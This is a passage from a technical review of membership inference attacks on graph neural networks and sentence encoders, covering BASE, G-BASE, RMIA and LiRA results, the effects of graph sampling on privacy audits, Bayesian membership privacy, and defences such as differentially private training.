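| Node | Target's probability p | Shadow average m | BASE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical paper | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Unusual paper | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

*Invented example. Ranking by the target's probability puts the typical paper first, and BASE puts the unusual paper first.*

Because p cannot exceed 1, an easy node can never get a high score. With a shadow average of 0.90, the maximum is 0.53. On Cora, with eight shadow models, the threshold that kept the false positive rate at 1% was about 0.60. A node reaches that threshold only if the target's probability is about 1.5 times the shadow average, which is impossible when the average is above 0.66. Half of the shadow models in this test had trained on the node. If those models give its class a probability near 1, the other half must average below about 0.32 for the node to reach the threshold.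 At this false positive rate, BASE therefore mostly finds nodes that models get wrong unless they have trained on them.

The ratio is less trustworthy when both probabilities are tiny. A node with p = 0.05 and m = 0.01 scores 0.83, although the target still assigns the true class a very low probability. Random differences between training runs could easily produce such a gap.

### RMIA and LiRA

Lassila and colleagues compare BASE with two leading attacks on models of independent records, such as images. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduced RMIA, which computes the ratio p/m for the tested item and for many random items from the population. The score is the share of random items for which the tested item's ratio is at least γ times as large as theirs.

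At γ = 1, the RMIA score is the item's rank by p/m. The BASE score also rises with p/m, so both attacks put the items in the same order and have the same ROC curve. Lassila and colleagues proved this equivalence for the case where RMIA compares each item with the whole population. BASE needs fewer queries because it doesn't use comparison items. This matters most to an attacker who tests only a few nodes, since an auditor who tests every node has to compute all the ratios anyway.

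The equivalence also weakens one of the arguments for RMIA. Zarifzadeh and colleagues say that attacks that don't compare against random items underperform at every false positive rate. At γ = 1, that comparison only rescales the scores of a given target model, so RMIA's lead over older attacks must come from something else, possibly the way it averages the shadow models' probabilities.

LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, converts each probability to log(p/(1 − p)) and fits two normal curves per item, one to the values from shadow models that trained on it and one to the values from those that did not. The score is the ratio of the likelihoods of the target model's value under the two curves.

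Unlike BASE, LiRA can identify an easy node as a member. Suppose models that trained on a node give its class a probability of about 0.99, and models that did not give it about 0.90. After the conversion, these become 4.6 and 2.2. If each group varies by only about 0.5, a value of 4.6 from the target model is strong evidence of membership. BASE would score the same node at 0.51, close to its score for a node with no evidence either way. But LiRA has to estimate how much each group varies, which takes many shadow models.

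### What G-BASE adds

BASE treats a node as if it had no neighbours. In a GNN with two layers, however, adding a node to the query graph also changes the predictions for every node within two steps. If the target trained with the node present, its weights should fit the neighbours' labels better when the node is there. Lassila and colleagues derive an optimal test that takes this into account by replacing the loss ℓ with

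S = ℓ + Σᵤ (loss on u with the node present − loss on u with the node absent)

The sum runs over all neighbours u within range that were in the training set. The attacker computes S for the target and for each shadow model, then uses these values in the BASE formula.

For example, suppose the target gives a paper's true class a probability of 0.60. The paper has one neighbour in the training set, and the target gives that neighbour's true class 0.80 when the paper is in the query graph and 0.50 when it is absent. Then exp(−S) is 0.60 × 0.80 / 0.50 = 0.96. If every shadow model gives the paper's true class 0.50, and the neighbour's probability is the same with or without the paper, the shadow models' average exp(−S) is 0.50. The score is 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.50) = 0.66, compared with 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.50) = 0.55 from BASE.

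The attacker does not know which neighbours were in the training set, so the optimal test averages over all possible training sets, weighting each by its probability given the target model. This is far too much to compute, and G-BASE, the practical version, takes several shortcuts:

- **It samples 8 to 32 guesses about who else was in training.** The simplest method tosses a coin for each node. A second uses the BASE scores as membership probabilities. A third, Markov chain Monte Carlo, makes repeated small changes to a guess and tends to keep those that fit the target model better.
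- **It reuses the same shadow models for every node and every guess.** Exact sampling would require separate models for each combination. With 1,000 nodes, eight guesses and eight models per guess, that would be 64,000 models.
- **It assumes that a node's features and edges, without its label, barely affect the trained weights.** Lassila and colleagues justify this by the behaviour of models trained on very large data sets.

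Guesses that take the target model into account improved the attack on some graphs but not on others. With eight shadow models, replacing coin tosses with guesses from BASE raised the share of members that G-BASE found at a false positive rate of 1% from 8.42% to 15.55% on Cora and from 11.32% to 20.25% on Citeseer. But against a GCN trained on Flickr, coin tosses gave the highest AUC, 0.605, compared with 0.577 for guesses from BASE and 0.575 for the Markov chain. Lassila and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guesses would matter more if the shadow models matched the guesses. If so, G-BASE does not yet closely approximate the optimal test.

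### Results with few shadow models

The experiments used Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, Flickr, Amazon-Photo and Github. The main results for each data set are for whichever two-layer architecture (GCN, GraphSAGE or GAT) classified best. Lassila and colleagues averaged every result over ten target models. They trained the shadow models in pairs on complementary random halves of the nodes, so exactly half of the shadow models had trained on any given node.

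They also strengthened the older attack classifiers, which learn membership from prediction vectors, by training them on the outputs of several shadow models.

| Data set (target) | Attack | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Members found at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (GCN) | Classifier | 0.691 | 3.13% | 0.50% |
| | LiRA | 0.819 | 8.21% | 1.15% |
| | RMIA | 0.815 | 15.63% | 3.77% |
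| | BASE | 0.815 | 15.66% | 3.77% |
| | G-BASE | 0.774 | 15.55% | 5.83% |
| Pubmed (GraphSAGE) | Classifier | 0.499 | 0.97% | 0.09% |
| | LiRA | 0.531 | 1.16% | 0.10% |
| | RMIA | 0.572 | 2.85% | 0.45% |
| | BASE | 0.572 | 2.85% | 0.45% |
| | G-BASE | 0.630 | 5.24% | 1.16% |
| Flickr (GCN) | Classifier | 0.500 | 1.03% | 0.13% |
| | LiRA | 0.514 | 1.07% | 0.08% |
| | RMIA | 0.562 | 1.97% | 0.24% |
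| | BASE | 0.562 | 1.97% | 0.24% |
| | G-BASE | 0.605 | 2.97% | 0.46% |

*Results of Lassila and colleagues with eight shadow models. The classifier receives the prediction for the node alone. G-BASE uses guesses from BASE on Cora and Pubmed, and coin tosses on Flickr.*

The classifiers did no better than guessing on Pubmed and Flickr. G-BASE found nearly twice as many members as BASE on Pubmed at a false positive rate of 1%, so the neighbours carry extra information on that graph. Including the neighbours lowered the AUC on Cora. If G-BASE is closer to the optimal test, it should beat BASE on every graph, so its approximations probably add noise that outweighs the benefit on Cora.

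G-BASE's lead on Cora at a false positive rate of 0.1% is not reliable. If about half of Cora's 2,708 papers are non-members, that rate allows only one of them to be misclassified as a member, so a single unusual paper can set the threshold. The results also varied between target models by about 2.5 percentage points for BASE and 2.9 for G-BASE, more than the difference between the two attacks.

How reliable an accusation is depends heavily on the size of the graph. If half the candidates were members and the false positive rate were 1%, about 94% of BASE's accusations on Cora would be correct, compared with about 75% of G-BASE's on Flickr. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, these shares would fall to about 14% and 3%.

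#### How much the calibration contributes

BASE, RMIA and LiRA all use the node's true class, whereas the older classifiers were designed to use only the model's outputs. Some of the gap between them may therefore come from knowing the class rather than from calibration. Khosla's attack classifier would have been a fairer baseline because it receives the loss along with the prediction vector.

A rule that calls every correctly classified node a member also uses the true class, but needs no shadow models. Its AUC is one half plus half the gap between training and test accuracy. The Flickr models had a training accuracy of 57.5% and a test accuracy of 47.4%, which gives an AUC of 0.55. For Pubmed, the accuracies were 96.3% and 87.3%, which gives 0.545. BASE was only slightly better than this rule on both data sets, and LiRA was worse. But the rule can't be used at a false positive rate of 1%,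 because it labels every correctly classified non-member a member. On these graphs, calibration therefore helps mainly at low false positive rates, where even BASE finds only 2% to 3% of the members.

When tuning their target models, Lassila and colleagues also accepted only settings with an average gap of at least eight percentage points between training and test accuracy, because smaller gaps make models harder to attack and the attacks difficult to tell apart. They consider such a gap realistic. But *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of test loss to training loss, so better-regularised models would probably leak less than these results suggest.

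### Where LiRA wins

With 128 shadow models, LiRA was clearly the best attack on the two small citation networks.

| Data set | Attack | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Members found at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | LiRA | 0.892 | 35.52% | 20.30% |
| | BASE | 0.827 | 19.79% | 6.79% |
| | G-BASE | 0.784 | 19.16% | 9.04% |
| Citeseer | LiRA | 0.916 | 47.50% | 27.87% |
| | BASE | 0.850 | 24.00% | 7.21% |
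| | G-BASE | 0.835 | 26.04% | 10.28% |
| Pubmed | LiRA | 0.566 | 3.37% | 1.12% |
| | BASE | 0.575 | 3.35% | 0.65% |
| | G-BASE | 0.631 | 5.57% | 1.39% |

*Results of Lassila and colleagues with 128 shadow models.*

LiRA could not beat an optimal attack by such a margin, so "Bayes-optimal" in the paper's title describes the ideal test rather than the attacks themselves.

*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) explains why the ranking depends on the number of shadow models. BASE estimates one number per item, the average over all shadow models. LiRA estimates four, a mean and a variance for each of its two curves. With eight shadow models, it estimates each variance from only four values. With fewer than 64 shadow models, the released version of LiRA avoids this problem by using a single variance for all items, but it then loses the detail that distinguishes it from simpler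 attacks. In Brännvall's tests on images and tables, the more complex attacks overtook the simpler ones at around 32 to 64 shadow models. Brännvall did not test graphs, but the results on Cora and Citeseer follow the same pattern.

Pubmed fits it less well, because LiRA barely caught up with BASE there. Lassila and colleagues attribute such differences to how closely the converted probabilities follow a normal curve. Brännvall gives a reason to doubt this, because for one image classifier, 74% of the curves for members failed a test of normality, yet attacks based on normal curves still did best. Another possibility is that training on a Pubmed node leaves only a weak trace in the node's own prediction, in which case better estimates of the two curves would help little. G-BASE's success on Pubmed is compatible with this, since G-BASE also uses the neighbours' predictions.

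Lassila and colleagues treat attacks with many shadow models as proofs of concept, because training that many is often infeasible for large data sets. But training 128 two-layer networks takes little compute on a graph the size of Cora. An auditor of a small graph should therefore run LiRA as well, since BASE alone would greatly understate the leak.

### Choosing the threshold in advance

Several of the earlier attacks on embeddings left it unclear how a real attacker would choose a threshold. Lassila and colleagues tested a way to choose one without knowing any members of the target's training set. The attacker uses some shadow models to attack the others and, for each one attacked, finds the threshold that gives a false positive rate of 1%. The attacker then uses the average of these thresholds on the real target.

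With ten practice targets and eight other shadow models, BASE had an actual false positive rate of 1.08% on Cora, 0.87% on Citeseer and 0.90% on Pubmed. It found 17.2%, 22.2% and 2.9% of the members, respectively, about as many as with a threshold chosen in hindsight. The practice targets were trained the same way as the real ones, so an attacker who does not know the training procedure should expect larger errors.

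According to a shortcut from Zarifzadeh and colleagues, a threshold of 0.99 should give RMIA a false positive rate of about 1% when γ = 1. Lassila and colleagues found lower false positive rates. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, this threshold flagged 0.11% of non-members and 1.90% of members. If half of the comparison items are members, the two rates should average about 1%, as they do here, with members making up most of the top 1%. This does not explain the result on Citeseer, where the threshold flagged no nodes even though the top 1% should have contained some.

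### An attacker who knows the whole graph

In the main tests, the attacker knows the whole graph, including every node's label, as well as the target's architecture and training settings, and lacks only the list of training nodes. An organisation auditing its own model has all this information, but an outsider rarely does.

Membership can be sensitive even when everything else is known. *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* gives the example of a social network that trains a mental-health classifier on users it has flagged as vulnerable, partly because of posts they deleted. An attacker who already knows everyone's friends and age range could still learn from a user's membership that the user was flagged. But these users are not a random half of the network, so shadow models trained on random halves would poorly predict the target model's behavior. The attacker would also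 need a different prior probability λ for each person, since some people were much more likely to be selected than others.

BASE needs only the node's features and true class, plus shadow models that can classify it. G-BASE also needs the features, labels and edges of the surrounding nodes. An outsider who knows one person's record but not their contacts could use only BASE, and would miss the gains that G-BASE achieved on Pubmed and Flickr.

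For attackers who cannot train new shadow models for each node they test, Lassila and colleagues provide an offline version of BASE that uses only shadow models that did not train on the node. These models give the node's class a lower probability on average, so the attack compensates by raising their average, m, to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, an average of 0.20 becomes 0.45, and the unusual paper from the first example scores 0.57 instead of 0.75. The attacker can tune α on a practice target. With four such shadow models per node, offline BASE found 16.5% of Cora's members at a false positive rate of 1%, about the same as the full version with eight.

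#### Tests with the wrong training procedure

Lassila and colleagues also tested an attacker with mistaken assumptions about the target. The target trained on 35% of the nodes, while the shadow models trained on 50% and used a different architecture and optimiser.

| Attack | Cora: AUC | Cora: members found | Citeseer: AUC | Citeseer: members found | Pubmed: AUC | Pubmed: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
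| Classifier | 0.579 | 1.95% | 0.640 | 2.70% | 0.508 | 1.00% |
| LiRA | 0.620 | 1.39% | 0.645 | 1.77% | 0.520 | 1.06% |
| BASE | 0.715 | 3.83% | 0.746 | 6.63% | 0.555 | 1.70% |
| G-BASE | 0.679 | 3.86% | 0.693 | 8.34% | 0.579 | 2.54% |
| BASE, offline | 0.708 | 6.34% | 0.757 | 13.06% | 0.557 | 2.37% |

*Results with mismatched shadow models. "Members found" is at a false positive rate of 1%. The offline attack uses four shadow models per node and the others use eight.*

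All the attacks became weaker, and LiRA lost the most, with a drop of 20 points in AUC on Cora. BASE still had an AUC of 0.715 there, but this overstates the attack's robustness, because at a false positive rate of 1% it found only about a quarter as many members as it did with matching shadow models.

Offline BASE found more members than the full version on all three graphs, although it used less information. Shadow models of the wrong kind may lead to a wrong estimate of how much training on a node raises its probability, and the offline version does not use the shadow models trained on that node.

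This test still let the attacker train the shadow models on the same graph as the target. The older classifiers from He and colleagues worked about as well against a Cora model when the shadow data came from Citeseer. BASE could not use Citeseer this way, because its shadow models have to classify the node under test, and a model trained on Citeseer has different input features and classes. An attacker with a separate graph of the same kind, such as records from another hospital in the same format, could run offline BASE, but Lassila and colleagues did not test how well this works.

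## How the training graph was drawn and which edges the attacker supplies

Lassila and colleagues trained their main target models on a random half of each graph, so every node was equally likely to be a member. Organisations seldom collect graphs this way. A health office that traces contacts, for example, starts from known patients and follows their connections, so people with many contacts enter the data far more often than isolated ones. Khosla tested how much membership inference depends on how the training graph is drawn and on which edges the attacker includes in the query.

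### Random and snowball samples

In random sampling, the model's owner picks nodes with equal probability and keeps an edge only if both of its ends were picked. When the sample is small, the picked nodes lose most of their edges. When Khosla picked 10% of Cora's nodes, the average number of neighbours fell from 3.9 to 0.32, so at least two thirds of the training nodes had no neighbours.

Snowball sampling builds the training set by following edges. Khosla started with ten random nodes from each class, added up to three random neighbours of each, and repeated this for each newly added node until the training set was full. With 10% of Cora's nodes, this left an average of 1.68 neighbours per node. Well-connected nodes are more likely to enter the sample because more edges lead to them, while regions far from the starting nodes may be missing.

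Kennedy-Shaffer, Qiu and Hanage (2021), in *Snowball Sampling Study Design for Serosurveys Early in Disease Outbreaks*, recommend snowball sampling to epidemiologists because it finds more infected people. They simulated an outbreak in which about 5% of the population had been infected and looked for a symptom that 5% of infected people have. At least one infected person with the symptom appeared in 97% of the snowball samples, compared with 77% of random samples of similar size. The same sampling method makes membership in the sample sensitive, since everyone in it either was infected or had contact with an infected person.

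### Three query graphs

Khosla queried each trained model with three versions of the graph:

- **Original split:** the edges among training nodes and the edges among test nodes, but none between the two groups.
- **Full graph:** all edges.
- **No edges:** every node on its own.

An outside attacker could realistically use the full graph or no edges, but not the original split. To build that split, the attacker would have to know which nodes are members and delete every edge between them and non-members. In that graph, every neighbour of a member is also a member, so knowing one member would reveal that every node connected to it is a member too. The original split is more useful to an auditor who wants to see how the model behaves on the graph it trained on.

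The experiments used Cora, Pubmed and Chameleon, a network of 2,277 Wikipedia articles with about 28 neighbours each. Linked papers in Cora and Pubmed usually share a class, but linked articles in Chameleon usually do not. Khosla trained two-layer GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE models on 10% or 50% of the nodes.

Khosla used no shadow models, because their quality would have affected the results. Khosla trained the attack classifier on the true membership of 10%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the nodes and tested it on the rest, giving it each node's prediction vector and loss. With the smaller Cora training set, 10% meant 27 members and 244 non-members, and the attack achieved an advantage of 0.76 against a GCN trained on a random sample and queried with the original split. With 80%, the advantage was 0.88. An outsider would rarely know so many members, so the differences between settings are more informative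 than the absolute figures. The journal that published the study lists the results of Khosla's code as reproduced.

| Data set and sampling | GCN: original | GCN: full graph | GCN: no edges | GraphSAGE: original | GraphSAGE: full graph | GraphSAGE: no edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Cora, snowball | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
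| Chameleon, random | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Chameleon, snowball | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Pubmed, random | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pubmed, snowball | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

*Membership advantage in Khosla's experiments when the target trained on half the nodes and the attacker knew the membership of 80%.*

The original split gave the highest advantage in nearly every setting. Adding the edges between members and non-members often lowered the advantage sharply for GCN and GAT. On Chameleon with random sampling, GAT's advantage fell from 0.80 to 0.16, while GraphSAGE's fell only from 0.82 to 0.60. Khosla suggests that averaging over more neighbours makes members and non-members harder to tell apart, and that GraphSAGE is less affected because it keeps a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours.

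Snowball sampling generally gave a higher advantage than random sampling. Khosla attributes this to its uneven coverage, since the model is trained repeatedly on similar neighbourhoods and behaves differently elsewhere. One exception was the GCN trained on 10% of Cora with the original split, where the advantage was 0.73 for snowball sampling and 0.88 for random sampling.

#### The exception on Pubmed

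With random sampling, the models trained on half of Pubmed leaked almost nothing. The GCN's advantage with the full graph was 0.02. Khosla reports the advantage at the threshold that maximizes it, so an attack with no information would also reach 0.02 on average with this many test nodes.

With snowball sampling, however, using the full graph raised the attack's advantage against the GCN from 0.20 to 0.33, even though the GCN's training and test accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. The attack may have been recognising well-connected nodes. A GCN's neighbour weights, 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), don't always add up to 1. For a node with 16 neighbours that have four neighbours each, they add up to 16/√64 = 2, and for a node with four such neighbours they add up to 1. The first node's vector therefore tends to be longer and its prediction more confident. Snowball sampling makes such nodes more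 likely to be members, so high confidence becomes evidence of membership even if the model has memorised nothing.

GAT and GraphSAGE average over neighbours, which keeps the total of the weights constant, and the attack's advantage against them with the full graph was only 0.09. This fits the explanation but does not prove it. A direct test would apply the same attack to a GCN trained on a separate random sample. If the attack still picked out the nodes in the snowball sample, it would be detecting their position in the graph.

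### When a larger gap comes with a smaller advantage

Olatunji and colleagues had already found in 2021 that overfitting was a poor guide to how much their graph models leaked. Khosla shows that the gap between training and test performance also depends on the query graph, so it can change even if the model stays the same.

| Query graph | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Performance gap | Advantage |
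|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 98.7% | 77.8% | 21.2% | 0.88 |
| Full graph | 95.8% | 79.9% | 16.6% | 0.35 |
| No edges | 99.0% | 62.1% | 37.2% | 0.75 |

*GCN models trained on a random 10% of Cora, with an attacker who knows the membership of 80% of the nodes. The gap is the drop from training to test accuracy as a share of training accuracy.*

Removing the edges of the original split raised the gap from 21% to 37% but lowered the advantage from 0.88 to 0.75. Most members had no neighbours in training, so removing the edges hardly affected the model's predictions for them. Non-members had about 3.5 neighbours each in the original split, and the model misclassified many more non-members once those edges were gone.

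The same difference in neighbours may explain why the advantage fell. With the original split, the attack classifier compares predictions for nearly isolated members with predictions for well-connected non-members, and it can probably learn to recognise the lack of neighbours. Removing the edges takes away this clue. But it would have raised the advantage of a simpler attack, which labels every correctly classified node a member, from 0.21 to 0.37. The effect of removing the edges on the model's exposure therefore depends on the attack.

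In this case, leaving out the edges more than doubled an outsider's advantage over the other realistic query, the full graph, from 0.35 to 0.75. Against the GCNs trained on snowball samples of half of Cora, the full graph gave a slightly higher advantage, 0.37 compared with 0.32 without edges. Khosla expects stronger attacks to alter the edges deliberately, and G-BASE already does this in a simple way by querying a node's neighbours with and without the node.

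### Why membership can show without the model

Researchers audit differential privacy by comparing an attack's advantage with the highest advantage the guarantee allows, which is (exp(ε) − 1)/(exp(ε) + 1) when δ = 0. If an attack on a model with a claimed ε of 1 has an advantage of 0.60, the auditor concludes that ε must be at least log(1.60/0.40), or 1.39, so the claimed guarantee is wrong.

This reasoning depends on members and non-members being exchangeable, meaning that swapping a member's record with a non-member's does not change the joint probability of all the records. Khosla proves that exchangeability does not hold in general for inductive training on graphs, because a node's record includes its neighbourhood in the training graph.

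In a row of four people, A–B–C–D, each person knows only the people next to them. If the owner chooses two of them at random for training, all six pairs are equally likely. If the owner picks A and B, the training graph contains the edge between them, and A's record lists B as a neighbour. If the owner picks A and C, who are not connected, A's record should list no neighbours. B is A's only possible neighbour, and A's record can list B only if B is in the training set. An attacker who learns that A had a neighbour in training can therefore conclude, without querying the model, that B was a member.

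With snowball sampling, the sets are no longer equally likely. If the owner starts from a random person and adds one random neighbour, only three pairs can occur: A and B, B and C, or C and D. An attacker who knows the method and that A is a member can be certain that B is one too, even if the model returns random numbers.

Attack success on such graphs is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on the privacy budget. An advantage of 0.60 could come partly from how the owner drew the sample, even if the training procedure satisfies its guarantee.

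#### The same problem outside graphs

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty for ordinary records. In its version of the coin game, all the members might come from one hospital and the non-members from others. The combined effect of the members' records on the model can reveal which hospital they came from. Differential privacy limits the effect of one patient's record, which does little to hide what the patients have in common. In the extreme case where all n members are identical, the guarantee only limits the ratio of probabilities to exp(nε) instead of exp(ε).

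Humphries and colleagues also divided census and criminal justice records into two clusters of similar people, trained models on one cluster and took the non-members from the other. Standard attacks were then nearly perfect even against some models trained with differential privacy. They stress that this is not a flaw in differential privacy, because its guarantee does not cover what a group has in common.

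#### Audits that remain valid

Khosla notes that exchangeability holds if the owner picks the training nodes at random and the full graph stays fixed throughout training. The same argument seems to work for an inductive model if the owner samples at random and the attacker takes every neighbourhood from the full graph, since a node's record is then the same whether or not it was in training. The privacy guarantee must also cover whole nodes, including how adding a node changes its neighbours' inputs.

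An auditor who can retrain the model can use a more general method, fixing all the training records except one and tossing a coin to choose between two candidates for the last place. Humphries and colleagues prove that the bound holds in this case. In the example, the auditor would keep A and let the coin choose between B and C. The attacker sees the model but not the training graph, so the sampling method doesn't reveal the result of the toss. This requires training many models, but two-layer networks on small graphs take little compute to train.

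### Judging privacy by the posterior odds

Snowball sampling also gives nodes different chances of being members. In the row of four people, B is in the sample with probability 5/8 and A with probability only 3/8. In *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, Yıldırım and Khosla (2026) propose a definition of privacy that includes these chances. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

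The prior odds are the probability that the sampling method includes a node, divided by the probability that it leaves the node out. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the released model is if the node was in training and if it was not. A procedure satisfies Bayesian Membership Privacy with parameters ε_L and ε_R if, for every node and every possible output,

exp(−ε_L) ≤ posterior odds ≤ exp(ε_R)

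The attacker knows the graph, all features and labels, the sampling method and the training procedure, but not which nodes the owner sampled.

The two limits can differ because membership and non-membership are not always equally sensitive. A right-sided version keeps only the upper limit, which stops the attacker from becoming too sure that someone is a member, and suits a model trained on patient data. A left-sided version keeps only the lower limit. Yıldırım and Khosla give the example of a company that trains a model on data about employees shortlisted for leadership. An attacker who learns that a colleague is a non-member also learns that the company passed them over.

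In the following invented example, the released model is three times as likely if the node was in training as if it was not, both for a well-connected node and for a peripheral one.

| Node | Prior probability | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.80 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Peripheral node | 0.05 | 0.053 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

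With ε_R = 2, the posterior odds must not exceed exp(2), or about 7.4. The hub is above this limit and the peripheral node is far below it, although the evidence from the model is the same for both. Raising the peripheral node's posterior odds to 12 would require a likelihood ratio of 228.

No training method can reduce ε_R below the logarithm of the highest prior odds. Here that limit is log 4, or 1.39, and it would be the same if the owner released pure noise instead of a model.

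### Auditing with a thousand models

To estimate ε_R, Yıldırım and Khosla trained 1,000 models per setting, each on a newly drawn training graph. Each model in turn acts as the target. As in LiRA, the attack uses the other models to fit two normal curves per node, one for membership and one for non-membership. The weaker version of the attack compares the two likelihoods directly, while the stronger version also multiplies their ratio by the prior odds. The auditor counts the errors for each node, since every attack on every node must satisfy

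prior odds × true positive rate / false positive rate ≤ exp(ε_R)

Suppose an attack on a node has a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a likelihood ratio of 12. If the owner samples a quarter of the nodes at random, the prior odds are 1/3. The product of the ratio and the prior odds is 4, so ε_R must be at least log 4, or 1.39. A definition that limits only the likelihood ratio would require an ε of at least log 12, or 2.48. A statistical model combines the error counts of all nodes into an estimate of ε_R with a range of uncertainty.

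The tests used GCN and GAT models trained on 25% or 50% of the nodes in Cora and Citeseer. The size of the training sample and noise added to the last layer made the most difference. For a GCN trained on a random half of Cora, noise reduced the median estimate of ε_R from 8.0 to 4.8 when the attacker used the stronger test and no edges. Snowball sampling increased the leak on Cora but slightly reduced it on Citeseer, so Khosla's finding that it generally raises the attacker's advantage may not hold for every graph or measure.

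Accounting for the prior made the largest difference with snowball samples. For a GCN trained on a quarter of Cora, the stronger test with the full graph gave an ε_R of 6.1, compared with 11 under the definition that ignores the prior. Yıldırım and Khosla explain that the nodes with the strongest evidence tended to be ones the sampling rarely included. But an ε_R of 6.1 still allows posterior odds of about 450 to 1, which is close to certainty.

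The largest estimates are less certain than the ranges suggest. If a node produces no false positives in 900 trials, its false positive rate is probably below a third of a percent, which supports a likelihood ratio of about 300 and an ε of 5.7. Estimates of ε near 11 therefore depend on assuming that the nodes' error rates are spread evenly over all the values the definition permits.

At least one pair of estimates also conflicts with the theory. If the owner samples a quarter of the nodes at random, ε_R should be about one unit lower than the parameter that ignores the prior. For the GCN on Cora with the full graph, the stronger test gave median estimates of 5.4 for ε_R and 4.5 for the other parameter, so ε_R was higher instead. The weaker test gave 2.3 and 3.5, which fits the theory. Its range for ε_R was 2.2 to 2.4, well below 5.4, so the ranges do not account for what a better attack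 might find.

### Whether to charge the model for the sampling

Yıldırım and Khosla treat sampling as part of the algorithm, so their definition counts everything the attacker ends up believing. A 2013 approach to membership privacy instead limits how far the attacker's belief moves from the prior. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) counts less still. It defines memorisation as the causal effect of including a record in training and treats differences between the member and non-member populations as a bias to remove.

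An invented case shows where these views differ. A health office trains a model on a contact-tracing sample. Knowing only the sampling method, an outsider estimates a 5% probability that a certain woman is in the data. The published model works unusually well on people from her town, which suggests that the tracing reached the town, so the outsider raises the estimate to 40%. The model also fits her own record better than her neighbours' records, so the outsider raises it to 60%.

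Even and colleagues would attribute to the model only the effect of her own record, the rise from 40% to 60%. This is the right quantity for testing whether a training procedure memorises individuals, and deleting her record and retraining would remove it. But her figure would still be 40%, because the rest of her town would remain in the data. Withholding the model would return her figure to 5%. The office could lower it further only by sampling differently or keeping its method secret.

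The rise from 5% to 60% seems the fairer measure for deciding whether to publish the model, because publication causes all of it. The final 60% also matters to her, but reporting it without the 5% would attribute to the model what the outsider already believed. The difference is small in this case, but for the hub in the earlier example, the prior was already 80% and the model added only 12 percentage points.

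Someone who wants to prove that a company used their data needs the narrower, causal measure, because everyone else in the woman's town would also reach 40%, including people the office never traced. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can establish an attack's false positive rate without a proper sample of non-members. On a graph, those non-members would need similar positions in the network and the same chance of selection as the person making the claim.

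## What defences do and what they cost

The owner of a model that reveals its training data can change how the model trains or change what outsiders receive from it. The second option takes less computation because it does not require retraining, but it leaves any memorised data in the weights.

### Adversarial training for sentence encoders

Song and Raghunathan trained their dual encoders against a simulated attacker. A second network tries to recover the words or the author of a sentence from its embedding, while the encoder learns to do its usual task and make that network fail. To hide authorship, the encoder minimises

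λ · log P(author | Φ(b)) − log P(b | a)

The simulated attacker gives the first probability to the true author, the second comes from the encoder's usual objective, and λ sets the balance between them. This defence weakened inversion attacks by 30% and authorship inference by 80%. Hiding authorship barely affected the encoders' results on four sentence classification tasks. Hiding words worsened the results more, especially for the LSTM, presumably because those tasks depend on the words.

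Song and Raghunathan did not test this defence against membership inference, and there is little reason to expect it to help. Inversion and attribute inference can target the embedding of any sentence, even one the encoder has never seen. Membership leaks because training moves the two embeddings of a true pair closer together, and the second term of the objective still does that. Hiding authorship might even help an attacker who tests whole books, because a shared style limits the gain from averaging.

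*Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings of Text with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2026) presents a way to add noise to a document's embedding before sharing it. Its privacy guarantee is similarly limited, because it covers the document but not the encoder's training texts.

### Private training of text embeddings

Training with differential privacy, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise, defends against membership inference. Song and Raghunathan considered it computationally infeasible for their models, whose word embedding tables had over ten million parameters. They also noted that it is sensitive to its settings, which take many training runs to tune.

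Adding noise takes a lot of computation when the embedding table is large. With 25 negatives per true pair, an ordinary update on a five-word window changes at most 105 word vectors. But a private update has to add noise to every vector in the table, because an unchanged vector would reveal that its word was not in the batch.

*dpUGC* (2019) describes how to train Word2Vec with differential privacy. *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models* (2023) later addressed the problem of noise being added to every row of the embedding table, and reports minimal loss of utility for models with more than 30 million embedding parameters. Size alone is therefore no longer a good reason to rule out private training.

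Dual encoders have a further problem, because each sentence also serves as a negative example for the others in its batch. If gradients are clipped to length C, adding one record to a batch of B can change their sum by up to (2B + 1)C (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*). For Song and Raghunathan's encoders, which compared each true pair with 800 other sentences, this limit would be about 1,600C.

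Li and colleagues instead divide each batch at random into groups of about 16, compare records only within their group, and clip each group's gradient as a whole. One record then changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 2C, but the encoder has fewer negatives to learn from. They tested this on images and captions rather than on pairs of sentences. On a set of pictures of people, the encoder ranked the right description in its top ten for 15.5% of pictures before private training, 55.8% after private training at ε = 1, 65.9% at ε = 10, and 87.9% after training without privacy.

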